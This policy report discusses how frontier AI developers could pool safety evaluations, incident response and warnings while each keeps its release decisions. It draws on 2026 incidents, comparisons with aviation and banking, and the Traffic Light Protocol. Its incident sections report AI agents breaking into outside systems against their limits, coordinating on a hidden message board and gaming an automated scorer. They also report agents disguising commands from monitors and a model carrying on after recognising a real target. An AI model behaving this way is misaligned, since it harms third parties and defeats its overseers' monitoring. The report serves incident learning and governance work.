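# How AI developers could share safety testing and incident response while keeping their own decisions

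## What would developers share, and what would each still decide?

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones, and their competitors abroad include Mistral AI in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Each company decides alone whether to train a model, release it, restrict it, pause work on it or report on it. The right to make these decisions is its decision authority. Under proposals for safety cooperation, the companies would keep that authority but share the work of testing models for danger and responding to incidents in which a model does damage or gets around its limits.

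There is no agreed rule for which developers belong in the group. *California SB 53* (2025) defines frontier developers by computing power, as those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed, uses capability and sets no fixed threshold. Capability is closer to what matters, since a model trained with less computing power can be just as dangerous, but it is harder for outsiders to check. California's legislators seem to have expected problems with their computing threshold, because they ordered a yearly review of it.

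### Testing and response

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. To test for a danger such as breaking into computer networks, testers build tasks that simulate it. They give the model the tools an attacker would have and try hard to get its best performance, because otherwise they would understate the danger. Then they compare the score with a threshold. Other tests measure tendencies, such as whether a model steps outside its permissions during ordinary work. In red teaming, people search more freely for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system.

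Each developer would still decide what to do with the test results. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the decision remains its own. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves risk management to the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, and has public bodies verify what they claim.

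Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and repairing an incident. For example, after noticing odd network traffic or hearing from a victim, staff might stop the model, revoke its passwords, read the logs, tell those who need to know and fix the fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, uses the term more narrowly, for real-time containment and recovery by internal teams and affected parties. It treats incident reporting as a separate, one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority. Exchange between developers falls under a third category, information sharing, which the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes as a way to pool knowledge of specific risks. Under these definitions, a competitor not yet affected would hear of an incident only through information sharing.

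In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or acted outside its limits. California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower, and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that even the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for much of the industry, fell below the mandatory threshold. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. Incidents and near misses overlap, because an agent that escapes its test environment without breaking anything has acted outside its limits and nearly done harm. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants governments and companies to share such cases because aviation became safer by studying its near misses, The Independent Singapore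 reported in *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

### Why one developer's failure reaches the others

Developers rent computing power, buy training data and hire outside testers from some of the same suppliers. An intruder who gets into one supplier may therefore reach several developers. Many of them rely on Hugging Face, for example.

Developers build their models by similar methods, so their models can also share flaws. A jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that works on one model has a fair chance of working on another. The Frontier Model Forum's member firms evidently think this risk is common enough to justify some openness. *FMF Information-Sharing* reports that in March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.

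Developers also share the public's patience. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that people get very scared at any hint that some in the industry might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Governments react similarly. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government released the recommendations of its review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. It also announced plans that day for mandatory rules covering every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country, including OpenAI's competitors, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

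If developers share the damage from an incident, they have reason to prepare for it together. But Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that their published safety policies are strong on controlling releases inside one company and weak on what several would do at once. This is partly because everyone benefits when a developer pays for standby staff or slows down, but that developer alone bears the cost. Being vague about its plans also helps a developer bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. The comparison is limited, since a handful of companies whose staff know one another should find it easier to cooperate than strangers in a game. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026)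 draws a similar conclusion from the 2026 incidents, finding that a framework one organisation states for itself is not a standard for all the organisations an incident affects.

Some in the industry do not want more coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected it and holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint is strongest where large companies write rules for small ones, and fairly weak where one company warns another about a flaw in software they both use. Cohere itself later signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), along with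 OpenAI, Anthropic, six other companies and the leaders of nine countries. The signatories agreed that nobody can manage all these risks alone, and they favoured timely sharing of information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. They saw value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but did not commit to one. Google and Meta had not signed, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and neither had the American and Chinese governments.

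### The five steps of decision authority

Much of the argument over sharing treats a developer's control as a single thing, to keep or to lose. It is easier to handle in five steps:

1. Holding information: having the logs, the test results or access to the model.
2. Judging it: working out whether the facts point to a danger, and how grave a one.
3. Recommending action: advising the owner to pause, repair, restrict or warn.
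4. Acting on one's own systems: releasing, restricting or shutting down one's own model.
5. Acting on another's systems: doing any of this to a model that belongs to someone else.

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, buy the same software from one contractor to test models in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment. Alder's engineers discover that their unreleased model has found a hole in the sandbox and reached the open internet. They stop the run and send the other two companies the log, the software version and the method the model used. Engineers from all three companies repeat the test together. Birch's model escapes the same way. Cedar's does not, though nobody can tell whether it failed to find the hole or never looked for one. The group advises each company to repair the sandbox and to delay releasing any model whose safety evaluations ran inside it until the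 company has rerun them. Alder delays its release by two weeks, while Cedar repairs the sandbox and releases its model on schedule.

By the end of that week the three companies had shared the information, assessed it and recommended action together. Cedar still made its own decision about the release and may have decided badly, but it had seen its competitors' evidence and cannot later claim ignorance. If the group had used a key to Cedar's servers to block the release, it would have been acting on another company's systems, and Cedar would have needed to agree to that beforehand.

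California law similarly separates testing from release. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let a competitor test a model before deciding whether to release it.

Even the early steps reduce a developer's decision authority somewhat, though. The bundle includes the right to decide whether to report on one's own model, and a developer that commits to handing over every log of a certain kind gives up part of that right, even if nobody else can access its servers. Advice can also constrain a developer, because a company that ignores a joint recommendation to wait will face consequences if the recommendation becomes public and the model misbehaves.

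### From consultation to integrated command

The designs for cooperation differ mainly in which steps they pool. From the loosest to the tightest:

- Consultation: developers talk over a danger with one another, which pools a little of the judging and whatever information each cares to bring.
- Shared warnings: developers send one another agreed kinds of facts, often through an information-sharing centre with rules of confidentiality, and so pool the holding of information while each judges it alone.
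- Mutual testing: developers run safety evaluations on one another's models, which pools both holding and judging information about those models.
- Common testing body: one organisation sets or runs safety evaluations for several developers, pooling holding and judging and usually recommending as well.
- Unified command: several organisations lead one response under one plan, pooling holding, judging and recommending, while each keeps its legal authority and gives the orders on its own systems.
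- Integrated command: a joint commander directs resources that members have placed under that commander for a defined task, which pools action too, including action on another's systems.

Actual bodies will combine features of these arrangements. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an information-sharing centre that could also keep joint playbooks for incidents affecting several organisations, which is a step towards unified command. A common testing body may place embedded evaluators inside each developer. These are outside testers with ongoing, employee-level access. If an industry body also makes and enforces rules for its members, it becomes a self-regulatory organisation, the model that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Both unified and integrated command need a trigger to start the joint response, either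 an agreed condition or a decision by an agreed person. Members of an integrated command can attach caveats, which limit how the commander may use what they have contributed.

A full merger of projects goes further than integrated command, with one organisation owning the models and deciding everything about them. Mergers fall outside this report's question because no developer would have separate decisions left to keep.

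### Speed, trust and accountability

Speed covers both the time from detecting an incident to containing it and the time from detecting it to warning others. The two can differ widely. Alder could have stopped its model within minutes and told Birch a month later. Legal deadlines mostly apply to reports to government, not to warnings between developers. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials may pass the reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but competitors are not among the listed recipients.

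Trust here means a developer's willingness to share facts that could damage it, not friendly relations or the sharing of harmless facts. Alder's log, for example, contained evidence that its own model had got loose, and a competitor could leak that log or an injured party's lawyer could quote it. *AI Security Priorities* links continued participation to the credibility of the institution that receives the facts, particularly its clear governance and some proven value to participants.

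Accountability means that someone identifiable answers for each decision. The World Internet Conference would divide responsibility according to each party's actual control over models and permissions, its access to information and its ability to respond. By that standard, the engineers from Alder, Birch and Cedar answer for their advice, and Cedar for its release.

A design that does well on one of these tests tends to do worse on another. The clearest conflict is between trust and accountability, because the facts outsiders need to hold a company to account are the ones it least wants to share. Australia's review recommended exploring protections to support the reporting of incidents and near misses, and considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. The government's plan includes "significant penalties", but Piper Alderman, a law firm, pointed out that the announcement did not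 address limited-use protections, which restrict what the authorities may do with the contents of an incident report. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise reporting only the legal minimum. California exempted incident reports from its public records law, which should make companies more candid but means citizens cannot read the reports.

Haste also strains trust. First accounts of an incident are often wrong, so a developer that shares a log it only half understands risks needless embarrassment. If it waits until its engineers and lawyers agree, the warning comes late. Companies can avoid this problem by giving a warning without explaining it. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other technology companies jointly backed official American advice to move to new encryption standards, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some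 existing systems. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, one of the signatory companies, confirmed in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that it was a big deal and that he could not yet give all the details. People could act on the warning but had little means of checking it.

Asking every owner to agree before a shutdown makes it clear who is responsible, but the shutdown then has to wait for the slowest owner. A commander with the authority to shut down several companies' systems at once will act faster. However, if the shutdown proves needless and cuts off a hospital, the commander, the members who lent that authority and whoever raised the alarm can all blame one another.

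Preparation can ease this. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system that assigns responsibility for the response to working groups before any incident occurs. The groups are independent of the laboratories whose reports they receive, though technical staff from those laboratories rotate through the groups under recusal rules. In theory, this makes the response both fast and accountable, but it is still a proposal for a voluntary pilot, and it depends on someone having foreseen the kind of incident that occurs. Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that compromises a research laboratory's biosafety procedures could leave it unclear which of two groups should respond.

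## What happened in 2026 when each developer responded on its own?

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face in July, and one had entered an Australian government health portal in June. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during safety evaluations. Each developer investigated its own case and decided on its own whom to tell, so the dates give a fair idea of how well separate responses work. Most of those dates come from the developers.

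### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It had switched off some safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI set out what its staff knew and when:

- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules.
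- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- 5 July: After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- 6 July: OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.
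- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. The two compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible.
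- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

More than six weeks passed between the first of these signs and the attack. One team saw the message board in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that it existed or what it meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical and describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June fits Axios' account, because the run continued even though the responders had correctly identified the source of the problem. On 5 July the responders acted firmly, but the tests were running again within two days, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

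OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but the staff also received an alert on 27 June. The more useful change is that OpenAI now expects the staff it pages to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

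OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened and told the public a day later. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Other victims waited longer to be told. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to disclose that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that the company was still notifying service owners.

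Hugging Face had responded well with much less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion itself, rebuilt the affected machines, called in forensic specialists, informed the police and warned its users, all within days. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders.

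### The outside investigators

OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine part of the incident. It asked CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate its main technical findings, and it gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

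OpenAI first told the public that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Another developer that read only OpenAI's first account might have hidden its answer keys and assumed it was safe.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguises they found were all small in scale, but a competitor that receives such a log after an incident cannot assume it is accurate.

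The investigation had limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work, though the investigators said they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation or what it planned to fix, and they did not see its report before publication. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, while only OpenAI has described which staff saw which alert. The company had little reason to invent such an unflattering story, but it may have left things out.

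### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Australian officials said the agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal system, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

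The exact day in August is unknown, so OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Even a 10-day delay looks poor beside the same-day call to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. As far as outsiders know, it was under no such pressure in the Australian case.

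Australia's inquiry, the Rapid Review, recommended exploring protections for companies that report. Such protections would make sense if companies keep quiet because they fear the consequences, but the recommendation does not establish that fear caused OpenAI's delay. The kind of bureaucratic confusion OpenAI had shown in June and July could also explain a delay of this length.

The agent in the Medicare case was doing ordinary research, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test. A developer that responded to the July attack by checking only its cyber evaluations would have missed the Medicare case.

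### The tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day, when it found signs that its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it notified the contractor that had supplied the test environment and contacted the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It published its account on 30 July.

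The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Without Anthropic's review, some of these victims might never have found out.

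The contractor was Irregular, which tests models for several leading developers and had supplied the environment in all three cases. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic admitted that both sides could have checked the connections and monitored the runs better, and it approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Comparing the incidents with OpenAI's, it called its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct fits what its makers intend. That is fair for much of what happened but a little generous to Anthropic, because in all four runs of the most serious case the model eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic reported this openly and began talks with METR about an outside review with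 access to all the transcripts.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI therefore had a case of this kind as well as the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's role in Google's case is unknown, because Semafor counted only three companies and Irregular has not named its affected customers. It is also unknown when Google and Meta learned of their cases.

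Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, but the company's name matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models belonging to different customers targeted the real site, so one oversight at a supplier affected several competitors. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because a model in a hacking test behaves suspiciously all the time.

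No developer is known to have warned another privately, though a call may have gone unrecorded. Anthropic's public post encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Irregular was the obvious company to warn the others, since it knew which customers had run the scenario. It disabled the test and reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the problem, but it has not said when it told the rest. It also waited to publish its own account until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes, so the company with the widest view of the problem was the last to explain it.

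Anthropic kept searching and found a fourth case in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, and the company had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to find all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic published the result in September. The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident, on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better-sealed test environments would not have prevented that incident.

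### How long each step took

In the table, detection is when the developer connected an outside intrusion with its own model. Where only the month is known, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling the victim | Detection to telling other developers | Detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | No private warning known | 1 day |
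| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: three cases with Irregular | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days for two victims, longer for the third | No private warning known | 6 days |
| Anthropic: January case | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 2 months |
| OpenAI: case with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but public by 7 August |
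| Meta: case with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but public by 7 August |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The longest known delays came before detection, and they arose mostly inside single companies or between a company and its contractor. A developer cannot warn its competitors about something that its own staff have not noticed or understood. At OpenAI, people in one part of the company had facts that people in another part needed. OpenAI's remedy is to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may order a pause. It did not need Anthropic or Google to agree to that, and it did not need anyone's permission to call the Australian government in August.

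A shared arrangement could have helped more between 16 and 20 July. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they made the connection within a day. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. The two companies had been in contact on 17 July, but only as supplier and customer. If they had exchanged technical traces then, they might have made the connection up to three days sooner, provided that Hugging Face had already seen the server address. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and an earlier halt to the tests might have prevented that.

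The weekend's delay before Anthropic notified Irregular was also avoidable. Irregular typically completes a set of evaluations in 48 to 72 hours, so another customer's models could have gone through a full round of the faulty tests in those three days. There is no evidence that this happened, but a call on the Friday would have removed the risk with almost no effort. Irregular wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate, and a framework for sharing transcripts that the parties set up before they need it.

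Anthropic could also have started its search sooner. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system, and it told JFrog about the flaw the next day. If OpenAI had told other developers too, and Anthropic had searched as fast as it did later in the month, the victims of the April incidents would have learned of them about two weeks earlier. That speed is a generous assumption, because Anthropic was reacting to public news of a break-in at a company the whole industry relies on. A confidential note about a fault that OpenAI believed it had contained might not have prompted anyone to act. Anthropic's first review also missed the January incident, so developers could probably find old incidents faster if they shared methods for searching their records.

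Developers would also have had to help organisations outside their group. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse to analyse an attack, and developers could arrange such access for victims in advance. The Australian government and the companies that Claude entered needed someone to tell them that something had happened. A warning network limited to frontier developers would have left them out. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach the third victim.

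## How much can consultation and shared warnings achieve?

In the lightest designs for cooperation, developers share facts and opinions, and each decides alone. Anthropic could have called Irregular on that Friday in July without any institution. An institution helps when the person with the facts does not know who else needs them, or fears what the recipients will do with them.

### A forum, a duty to consult and a sharing centre

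In a standing forum, named people from each developer meet regularly and can call an extra meeting after an incident. Members may warn each other of dangers but don't have to, and the meeting's conclusions aren't binding. The forum helps mostly in an emergency, because an engineer at one company already knows whom to ask at another and whether that person is reliable.

A duty to consult goes a little further. A member promises to hear the others before it takes certain steps, such as restarting a test from which a model has escaped. It tells them what it plans to do, gives them a fixed time to reply, and then makes its own decision. European Union governments have a duty of this kind when they draft technical rules for products. They must notify the European Commission and normally wait three months for comments. They can skip the wait if the rule responds to an urgent threat to health or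 safety. Since 1996 the EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts may not enforce a rule against a company if the government skipped the notification.

For developers, the wait would need to be perhaps a day, and the exemption would need to be broader. No company should have to consult anyone before stopping its own model. The duty to consult makes sense only for steps that could increase the danger to others.

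An information-sharing centre replaces a round of phone calls with one trusted recipient. A warning would pass through it like this:

1. A developer's security staff submit the facts, including how other companies could look for the same problem. They attach a label that limits how far the warning may travel.
2. The centre's staff check the facts with the sender and strip out the names of the company, its employees, any victim and any unreleased model.
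3. They compare the warning with earlier ones, since two vague reports may describe one fault.
4. They send it to the members it could affect and, if the sender agrees, to outsiders such as a contractor.
5. Recipients search their records and repair their own systems. They may not use the warning to win the sender's customers or copy its research.
6. Recipients tell the centre what they found, so that the sender learns whether it was alone.

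Such a centre would have been well suited to handling the fault in Irregular's test environment. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, six days after Anthropic's public account. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". By 24 July, Anthropic knew enough to describe that issue, but it may not have known who else used the environment. A centre could have sent the description to every developer that day. Meta may have learned of its case well before it told the public, so outsiders cannot tell how much time this would have saved.

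### How the Traffic Light Protocol works

Security teams already have a common set of labels for such warnings, the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The sender picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than it allows has to ask the sender first. The table applies the labels to the hypothetical case of Alder, whose model escaped through a hole in a contractor's sandbox.

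| Label | Who may see the information | What Alder might send |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people on the call or in the meeting | The name and abilities of its unreleased model |
| Amber+Strict | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know | The log of the escape, for Birch's and Cedar's engineers |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the recipient who need it to protect themselves | The faulty version number and a temporary fix |
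| Green | The wider professional community, but not on public channels | Instructions for checking any sandbox for a similar hole |
| Clear | Anyone | A public notice after the repair |

With the labels, the sender doesn't have to negotiate over every message. But the protocol has no legal force of its own, so members need a separate agreement with penalties, such as suspension from the centre. The protocol also controls only where information goes, so Birch could obey an Amber+Strict label and still study the log to work out how good Alder's next model is.

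### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to a sharing centre. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that it is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI, DeepSeek and xAI are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up channels for sharing information, and its members signed their agreement 20 months later. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff spent a year of that time working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what would be shared. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

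The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from intruders, and what the Forum calls capabilities of concern. These capabilities include abilities that could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and a model's ability to act on its own. The agreement has no separate category for incidents. A developer whose agent had broken into a stranger's server could report it as a capability, but a contractor's badly configured test environment does not fit easily into any category.

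The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* records that members have used the agreement to share information of all the agreed kinds, from security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. Outsiders cannot tell from this how many warnings members shared or how quickly. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it, if at all.

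The best-known example of such sharing in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting Chinese distillation attempts, according to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. Cooperation was easy in this case because an outsider was to blame, all three companies were losing money to distillation, and none had to admit a failure. The summer's incidents were harder cases, and no private warning about them between Forum members is known, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belonged.

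The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, under the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure. There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the centre had opened, and *AI Security Priorities* was still proposing an information-sharing centre that year. Even if the government's centre opens as planned, it will mainly serve organisations such as power companies and hospitals, so developers would still need some way to warn one another.

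### What banks and airlines built

The Frontier Model Forum recommended in May 2026 that developers learn from cybersecurity, where the sharing of threat information is more mature. American finance has had a sharing centre, FS-ISAC, since 1999. Its members, about 5,000 firms in more than 70 countries, fund it and can submit reports anonymously. The centre's analysts circulate alerts under Traffic Light labels. When attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic in September 2012, the first banks affected shared technical details that helped others prepare.

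Aviation's system followed a failure to share a safety warning between airlines. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their approach clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

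The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic now sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read it, telephone the writer if they need more detail, and return the strip, keeping no record of who wrote it. They then put an anonymous version in a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify.

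ASIAS, a programme started in 2007, adds evidence that no individual would think to report. It pools flight-recorder data and crew reports from airlines that carry out about 99% of American commercial airline operations. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry's, but it cannot look up a named competitor's rate.

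| System | Who contributes | Who holds the information | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms | A non-profit the members fund | About 5,000 firms |
| NASA's reporting system | Individual aviation workers | NASA, which cannot punish them | More than 2 million reports since 1976, recently about 100,000 a year |
| ASIAS | Airlines and the FAA | MITRE | About 99% of US commercial airline operations |
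| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | The Forum and its members | 6 firms, with no public count of warnings known |

### Why people report, and why they hold back

A person who reports a mistake bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Having a neutral body hold the reports lowers that risk, because it has no licence to revoke and no competing product to sell, and protection from punishment lowers it further. Denmark tried something similar in 2001, when a new law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an international aviation safety group. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to protection. Reports of aircraft coming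 too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, which suggests that most of the growth came from less serious events, which people can learn from before anyone dies.

Anonymity would protect frontier developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but a Forum member that receives an anonymous warning knows it came from one of five other members, and a detail about the model or computing cluster may reveal which one. Developers would therefore depend more on rules about how recipients may use the information. Alder can tolerate Birch guessing where the log came from if Birch has promised not to exploit it and competition and liability law let both of them rely on that promise.

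Individual reporting may be the more promising idea to borrow. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board weeks before the company's incident leaders understood it. A confidential channel to a neutral body would let an engineer describe something odd without first persuading a chain of managers and lawyers. Companies would reasonably object that an engineer's note could expose trade secrets, so the neutral body would need to remove those as carefully as it removes names.

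Even with good protection, members may receive more warnings than they contribute. A developer that gets every warning regardless of what it shares has little selfish reason to spend an engineer's time writing one. The American government's automated system for exchanging signs of cyberattacks had this problem. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving its data and only six were contributing. Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the volume of data shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

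A club of six should get more contributions than a free public feed, because everyone can see which members report nothing. But a member that reports nothing may simply have had no incidents. Giving warnings only to members that contribute would punish free-riders, though it would also leave their models and customers exposed to known dangers. It seems better to require every member to report certain kinds of incident, which the members would have to agree on.

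### The Paris Call

Nine governments and nine companies took a step towards such an agreement on 9 November 2026. They signed a text that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. In its third commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers pledge "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems".

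The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those in cybersecurity. They also see value in classifying incidents the same way. The text covers serious cyber incidents, serious failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include near misses. Information could pass between companies and governments, among governments, or among companies. The signatories left the scope of any cooperation mechanism open. Policymakers separately promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

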